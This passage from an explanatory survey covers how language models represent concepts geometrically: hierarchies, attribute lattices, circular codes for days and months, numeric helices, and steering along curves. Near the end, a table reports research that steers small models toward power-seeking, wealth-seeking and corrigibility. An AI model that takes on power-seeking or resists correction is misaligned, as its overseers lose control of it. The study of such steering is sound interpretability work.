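The strongest direction, after a component common to all the words, separates plants from animals. Weaker directions separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that in any full binary tree, the leading directions make the broad splits before the fine ones, provided that similarity is positive and falls with distance.

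They tested this on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The main directions in vectors from Wikipedia counts and in Gemma's output vectors matched the prediction much better than after shuffling. The match also exceeded a stricter baseline that shuffles only the words within each tree. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, though still above the baselines.

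They also applied the right-angle test of Park and colleagues to vectors built from the fitted formula for tree distances, without a language model. The cosines were again close to 0. This result adds little, because any categories with a strong shared component would probably pass the test. The order of the splits is a more specific prediction, and it is better evidence that word statistics shape the hierarchy in Gemma. A model may still use the geometry, but the geometry alone cannot show that it does.

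### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The theory of right angles covers single tokens at the final layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth" in earlier layers. They adapted the derivative method that yields affine maps for relations such as country and capital. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", one map takes the vector of the child, "Osaka", to that of the parent, "Japan". Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of the children's vectors.

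They fitted separate maps for each level of five hierarchies and tested them on other branches. For example, maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania had to work for Asia and Africa. The test had two parts. One was to pick the right parent for a child by the largest dot product. The other was to change the model's answer by subtracting the vector for one parent and adding that for another. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, include a baseline that averages the vectors of each parent's children:

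| Hierarchy | Right parent, map | Right parent, average | Successful edits, map | Successful edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68 | 41 | 67 | 42 |
| Research topics | 52 | 29 | 35 | 5 |
| Persons | 89 | 47 | 65 | 10 |
| Organizations | 93 | 35 | 57 | 7 |
| Organisms | 72 | 44 | 57 | 18 |

Sakata and colleagues used only facts the model already knew, and they counted an edit as successful if it made the new parent more likely than the old one. The maps could be wrong at one level and right at the next. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, and they classified the dolphin as a cetacean but also as a fish.

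Both scores were highest when the inverse map used 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand in the model. These dimensions depend on the subject matter. A map from one hierarchy often picked the right parents in another, but edits with it failed much more often, and for some combinations almost never worked. So there seems to be no general "belongs to" direction that steers cities, athletes and animals alike.

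Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the arrangement of the vectors is similar across hierarchies. They used a topological measure, which compares the shapes of two clouds of points without matching individual points. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary texts. Part of this gap may come from how the data were prepared, because the hierarchies' vectors had passed through the inverse maps and the nouns' vectors had not.

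Context also moves a word's vector, which matters for any theory that gives each category a fixed place. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that asked about properties such as the word's category or sensory qualities. They measured how far and in what direction each word moved in 23 models. The first principal component explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variance in these movements, so they conclude that no single vector captures the effect of a prompt.

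Their other figures show more agreement than this suggests. The mean squared angle between a word's movement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees. Random movements would be at about 90 degrees. A prompt's effect is therefore partly common to all words and partly dependent on the word. Abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete words did.

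The word-specific part carries over between models, so it is not noise. Hu and colleagues predicted a word's movement in one model from the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had moved similarly in a second model. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also tended to have movements more like those in the most capable model, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation with model size was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

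### Categories as lists of attributes

Polytopes describe a category by its members or subcategories. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, starts instead from attributes. A bird has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle has these attributes and also hunts. Each attribute $m$ has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and a word with vector $v$ has the attribute if

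$$v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m$$

This condition cuts the space in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. A category is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so a category with all of another's attributes and more lies inside it.

Any two categories then have a "meet", which requires all the attributes of both, and a "join", the most specific category that contains both. A collection in which every pair has a meet and a join is a lattice. Xiong proves that attributes with thresholds always produce a lattice, as does any table of yes-or-no attributes, even a nonsensical one. Evidence about language models therefore has to come from how well directions recover real attributes.

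Xiong had GPT-4o choose and label attributes for words from five parts of WordNet, and estimated a direction for each attribute from the labeled examples. Xiong measured performance with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the true cases with few false positives. For animals and plants, directions in Gemma-7B scored 83 percent, compared with 45 to 48 percent for random directions. Scores were lower for events and for words about thinking, at 70 to 75 percent across three models. The best score for identifying which category contains which was 77 percent, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 67 percent for a method based on averages.

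The evidence for meets and joins is less convincing. The join of "dog" and "wolf" sensibly yields "canine" and "predator", but the meet of "horse" and "zebra" yields "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. One cause may be that Xiong's formula for the meet takes the smaller of the two strengths for each attribute, while something with all the attributes of both animals should have the larger.

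Points, regions and subspaces are easier to compare with a common test. *MAxBench* (2026) proposes two requirements for representing a concept such as animals. One should be able to read everything relevant to the concept from the representation (completeness) and nothing else (exclusivity). The benchmark mainly compares affine subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional analogues that need not pass through the origin. It also covers methods for curved shapes, but these currently work only for concepts whose values have an order, such as days or years, and not for animals.

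## Days, months and colours: values on a circle or curve

Mammal, bird and fish come in no particular order, so the corners of a simplex suit them. The days of the week do have an order, and it leads back to where it started. That rules out the simplest geometry. Suppose that going to the next day always added the same vector $v$. Seven steps from Monday end at Monday:

$$\text{Monday}+7v=\text{Monday}$$

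If "next day" added the same vector $v$ to every day, seven steps would lead back to the starting day, so $7v=0$. Then $v=0$, and all seven days lie at the same point. The same is true if the steps share a direction but differ in length. If they are $\alpha_1v,\dots,\alpha_7v$ with positive factors, their sum $(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_7)\,v$ is zero only if $v$ is. So if the days lie at different points, "next day" has neither a fixed shift nor a shared direction. The days could still lie on a line, but then the step from Sunday to Monday would be a long one in the opposite direction.

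A rotation has no such problem. Put the days on a circle and multiply by

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta=\frac{360^\circ}{7}\approx 51.4^\circ$$

Seven of these turns make a full circle. Each turn is an affine map whose constant term is zero. The maps from countries to capitals are also affine.

Word2vec's analogy method goes wrong on such a circle. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding Tuesday − Monday to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies at an angle of 136 degrees. Thursday is at 154 degrees and Wednesday at 103, so adding the step from Monday to Tuesday moves Thursday back towards Wednesday instead of forward.

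The proof rules out a single direction for "next day" as one concept, but not for a particular pair of days. Monday to Tuesday can have the same direction in English and French, or in many different sentences. The usual test is also misleading for a concept like "next day". The seven differences between consecutive days add up to zero wherever the days lie, so the average of any six of them is exactly opposite in direction to the seventh. Comparing each difference with the average of the others, as in the test on LLaMA-2, would therefore give a cosine of −1 every time, even for a perfect circle.

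### Changes that combine

Shifts and rotations can both be carried out one after another. Mathematicians call a set of changes a group if combining any two gives a change in the set, one leaves everything unchanged, and the set also contains a change that undoes each one. The seven shifts that move a day of the week ahead by zero to six days form a group.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define concepts through groups instead of directions. Let $f(w)$ be the vector for a state of the world $w$. The representation respects a change $g$ if

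$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)$$

The left side is the model's representation of the world after a change, and the right side is its representation of the old state with a matching change applied to the vector. A representation is "disentangled" if the space also splits into parts, each with any number of dimensions, and each kind of change affects only its own part.

Their example is a small world of pictures. An object moves around a grid, reappears on the opposite side when it leaves, and steps through a circular range of shades. They trained a network to compress these pictures into a few numbers and rebuild them. It used separate coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and shade, and each move became roughly a shift. The wrap-around disappeared, as it had to. Higgins and colleagues then wrote down a representation that keeps it, with a circle for each property and six dimensions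 in all:

$$x\mapsto\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{N},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{N}\Big)$$

They call this second representation linear, but not the first, using "linear" in the strict sense. A linear map must leave the zero vector in place, as a rotation does, whereas a shift moves it.

The definition takes the group and its division into parts as given, but more than one division may be possible. For example, the cycle of twelve months can be split, rather unnaturally, into a cycle of three and a cycle of four. This works because a month's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 fix its position in the year. Other groups cannot be divided as one would like. Three-dimensional rotation cannot be separated into three independent parts, because the result of turning an object about one axis and then another depends on the order. Finding the right changes is a separate problem, and *Symmetry-Based Disentangled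 Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that it takes an agent that can act on its surroundings. The definition also requires changes that can be undone, so it suits days better than a concept such as "is an animal".

Evidence that a language model represents the days of the week on a circle has to show that their vectors lie close to one plane, in calendar order. Finding a matrix that takes each day to the next is not enough. Such a matrix exists wherever the seven vectors lie, as long as they are linearly independent, as they almost always are in thousands of dimensions. In suitable coordinates, it rotates three planes at once, by 51, 103 and 154 degrees. It exists even if the days form a regular simplex, with every day equally far from every other.

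### Finding the circles

The seven days of the week can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and the twelve months in about 20 million. A search through enough planes could therefore find the days in order by chance, but not the months.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found both. They first had to say what makes a two-dimensional feature more than two one-dimensional ones. On their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ in either of two ways:

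- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The data are a mixture, and one component of it has fewer dimensions. An example is a set of dog breeds with one coordinate each, where only one coordinate is ever active.

A full circle is irreducible. However the axes are turned, knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and no straight line contains more than two points of the circle. But seven exact points on a circle would not meet the definition, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores that measure degrees of irreducibility. One is the smallest amount of information that the feature's two parts share under any rotation. The other is the largest share of the data within a narrow band around a line.

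To find candidate circles, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Describing a circle with only two dictionary vectors would require both at almost every point, and the training penalizes using many at once, so the autoencoder should learn a series of vectors around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. They grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and looked at the planes in which the result varied most.

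In GPT-2 they found the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. They also found days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They recognized few other features of this kind and do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

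### Do the models use them?

Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The number of correct answers was:

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles and cannot do the task, so a circle in the activations is no sign that the model calculates with it.

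For the other two models, they trained a linear probe to place each day at its proper point on a circle. Then they replaced one day's point with another's, for example Monday's with Thursday's, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts, so that only the circle held information about the day at that token. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a Thursday prompt, and it usually worked better than replacing the five strongest principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

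The plane from the sparse autoencoder also worked, although it wasn't trained on this task. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 in log odds, compared with 2.58 for the trained probe. When both were applied to layer 6 without retraining, the autoencoder's plane still gave a 2.32 lead, while the probe had no effect.

These swaps show that the plane is enough to determine the answer, but they reveal less about how the model gets from Monday to Wednesday. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to other positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the angle. This is good evidence for a two-dimensional code, but it doesn't show that the model rotates the point, because seven linear scores, one per day, would also divide the plane into seven wedges.

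In Mistral, the vector for "very early on Tuesday" lies a little toward Monday, and the vector for "very late on Tuesday" lies a little toward Wednesday. This also favors a circle over seven separate labels.

### Distance along a curve

If values can lie between Monday and Tuesday, we can ask how far apart any two values are. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature broadly as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The set can be a list, a tree, a line or a circle. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the short way around the year.

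They make two assumptions. The first is that each value $z$ has its own vector $\phi(z)$ of length 1, and that the vector changes continuously with the value. This already means that a line of values becomes a curve and a circle of values becomes a closed loop, though either may be bent out of shape. The second assumption concerns values that are close together. Their cosine similarity must depend only on the distance $d$ between them, and must fall as the distance grows:

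$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g(d^2),\qquad g'(0)<0$$

A short calculation shows what follows. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, and $g(0)=1$, so for small $d$

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step in the feature therefore produces a proportional step in the representation, always with the same factor, $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. Adding up these steps gives the theorem of Modell and colleagues that lengths *along the curve* match distances in the feature, up to a choice of unit. The straight-line distance between points far apart on the curve can be quite different, because the curve may bend back on itself.

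They tested this on three features. They measured length along a curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbors and taking the shortest route through those links.

- **Dates.** Vectors for "1st January" to "31st December", from an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, form a loop. Length along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. The cosine between dates far apart did not follow the calendar, which the theory allows.
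- **Colors.** Names of colors from the same model form a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange. The distances fit a color wheel only weakly.
- **Years.** The twentieth century forms a curve in GPT-2, in almost perfect order, but its lengths do not match the number of years. They match very well, with a correlation of 0.99, if the position of a year is $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901.

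Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithmic scale for years after the ordinary scale had failed, so it describes the data more than it confirms a prediction, and other scales that stretch recent years might fit as well. For colors and dates, the distances matched only after they reduced the vectors to a few principal components. The components they dropped contained more than noise, so a calendar or a color wheel describes only part of what the model represents about dates and colors.

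The circles that Engels and colleagues plotted in two dimensions also bend up and down in a third. Modell and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's layers mostly use vectors through weighted sums, and a curve that winds through more dimensions lets a weighted sum pick out more properties. For example, if the numbers 0 to 99 lay on a straight line, no weighted sum could separate odd from even numbers, but one could if an extra coordinate alternated between 1 and −1.

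### Numbers on a helix

Language models appear to have just such a coordinate. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers vary partly in a straight line and partly in cycles of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a cycle of 100 and fitted each number $a$ with a weighted combination of

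$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100$$

A line and a circle make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Here four circles share one line. Adding 1 to a number shifts it along the line and rotates it around all four circles, so the helix combines both kinds of change described at the start of this section.

Take 37 + 25. On the circle for the last digit, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72, the position of 2. On the circle for 100, the angles of 133.2 and 90 degrees add up to 223.2, the position of 62. This is the "clock" method, which other researchers had found earlier in small networks trained only on such sums. It requires more than adding the two vectors. The sum of the vectors for 7 and 5 points halfway between them, at 216 degrees, which is 6. Adding angles involves multiplying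 coordinates:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention in GPT-J's layers 9 to 14 moves both numbers' helices to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn that helix into the answer.

To test the fit, they ran a prompt with a wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the fitted vector for the right one. The table gives the resulting increase in the right answer's score at the best layer. The principal components and the polynomial have as many coordinates as the helix.

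| Task | Real vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than the principal components, even though those can follow whatever variation is strongest. The four circles without the line reach 6.83 for addition, so they account for most of the helix's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result can't be explained by nine coordinates being enough to fit anything. In the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, so the models must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

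The survey by Lee and colleagues lists one more spiral, for the periodic table, in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

### Linear, but not one-dimensional

Whether this evidence counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on which of Chris Olah's two claims is meant. A circle refutes the claim that each feature has a single dimension. It also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis if "direction" means one direction per feature. But a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so weighted sums of coordinates give a day's position in it, and the model can add the plane's contribution to those of other features. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their circles linear because they lie in a small subspace, and nonlinear only because this subspace has more than one dimension.

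Olah's second claim is that linear features grow stronger by scaling. The circles in GPT-2 fit this claim because their radius varies with the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

If a model represented Monday and Wednesday together by adding their vectors on the circle, the sum would point exactly at Tuesday and be about 1.25 times as long as one day's vector. Placing the seven days at the corners of a simplex would avoid this problem. Bending the circle into further dimensions would reduce it, although nobody has shown that this is why the circles bend.

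A different kind of network, the recurrent network, can learn a code that is nonlinear in the stricter sense. Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and keep a running vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained them to memorize a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 coordinates, marked a token's position in the sequence by the size of its contribution, not its direction. Csordás and colleagues compare this code to the layers of an onion.

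A made-up version with one coordinate shows the difficulty. Token A counts as 1 and token B as −1, and the value of the second token in the sequence is multiplied by 0.1.

| Sequence | Value |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of the value gives the first token. No single cutoff separates A from B as the second token, because the values for A (1.1 and −0.9) alternate with those for B (0.9 and −1.1). The network has to identify the first token and subtract its contribution before it can identify the second. Networks with 128 or more coordinates learned to give each position its own subspace, as the hypothesis predicts. Networks may therefore learn the onion representation only when they have too few coordinates for separate subspaces, and large language models have far more coordinates.

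### Steering along a curve

A curve makes steering harder even when it lies in a linear subspace. The vector halfway along the straight line from Monday to Wednesday points at Tuesday but has only 62 percent of the usual length. The vector halfway from Monday to Thursday has only 22 percent. The network may never have processed such vectors in training.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences in a case where the right output is known exactly. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the distribution's mean and spread. The average last-layer vectors for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, form a curve. The researchers started at 300 and steered toward 500 in two ways. A straight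 step toward the vector for 700 moved the mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. Following the curve moved the mean and largely kept the spread. An independent replication found the same difference.

Linear probes could still distinguish the means with 87 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became steadily less accurate on pairs further along, as expected if the direction turns. Steering through a sequence of such probe directions also kept the spread constant, at least between 300 and 500. The replication confirmed these patterns but could not reproduce the figures for how well probes can be interpolated, even with the original code.

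The softmax formula alone does not explain why the straight step fails. By that formula, a context vector halfway between two others gives each number a probability proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities. For exact bell curves with means of 300 and 700 and equal spread, the result is a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the *same* spread, so the straight step would be perfect. The widening must come from ways the model departs from this ideal. One likely cause is that the model's probabilities fall off less steeply in the tails than those of an exact bell curve, where a number four standard deviations from the mean is about 3,000 times less likely than the mean itself. This would make the halfway curve too wide. Another possible cause is that the model rescales its vectors just before the output, a step that the formula for context vectors leaves out.

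The model itself does not always stay on the curve either. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. A wide distribution is a sensible response to a sudden change, and it is a fault in steering only because the aim there was to change just the mean.

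For most behaviors, nobody knows the curve in advance. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) estimates it from examples. The method converts the model's vectors into new coordinates that can include products of the old ones, takes a straight step from one class average toward the other in those coordinates, and converts the result back. The straight path becomes a curve in the original coordinates. The table compares this method with adding the ordinary difference of means, using two small models. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of the matching answer to a two-way question, in percentage points. The remaining rows give the increase in a language model's rating of free text, out of 100. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction.

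| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
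| Humor | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

The curved method wins 10 of the 16 comparisons, loses 5 and ties 1, although Raval and colleagues describe it as consistently better. On Llama's free text, the straight step gains an average of 49 points, compared with 28 for the curved method. Corrigibility has the largest gain in one model and a small loss in the other, so being hard to steer in a straight line does not seem to be a fixed property of the concept.

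Their separate evidence that the activations are curved is weak. They take the ratio of two distances between points, one along the surface that a trained network has learned and one in a straight line, and treat any value other than 1 as a sign of distortion. But they measure the straight line in the network's compressed coordinates, whose scale is arbitrary, so a flat surface stored at half size would give a ratio of 2. The steering results don't depend on this measure, but they don't isolate the effect of curvature either, because the curved method also adapts the length and direction of each step to the starting point. A straight method that used a different vector for each region of the space might achieve some of the same gains.
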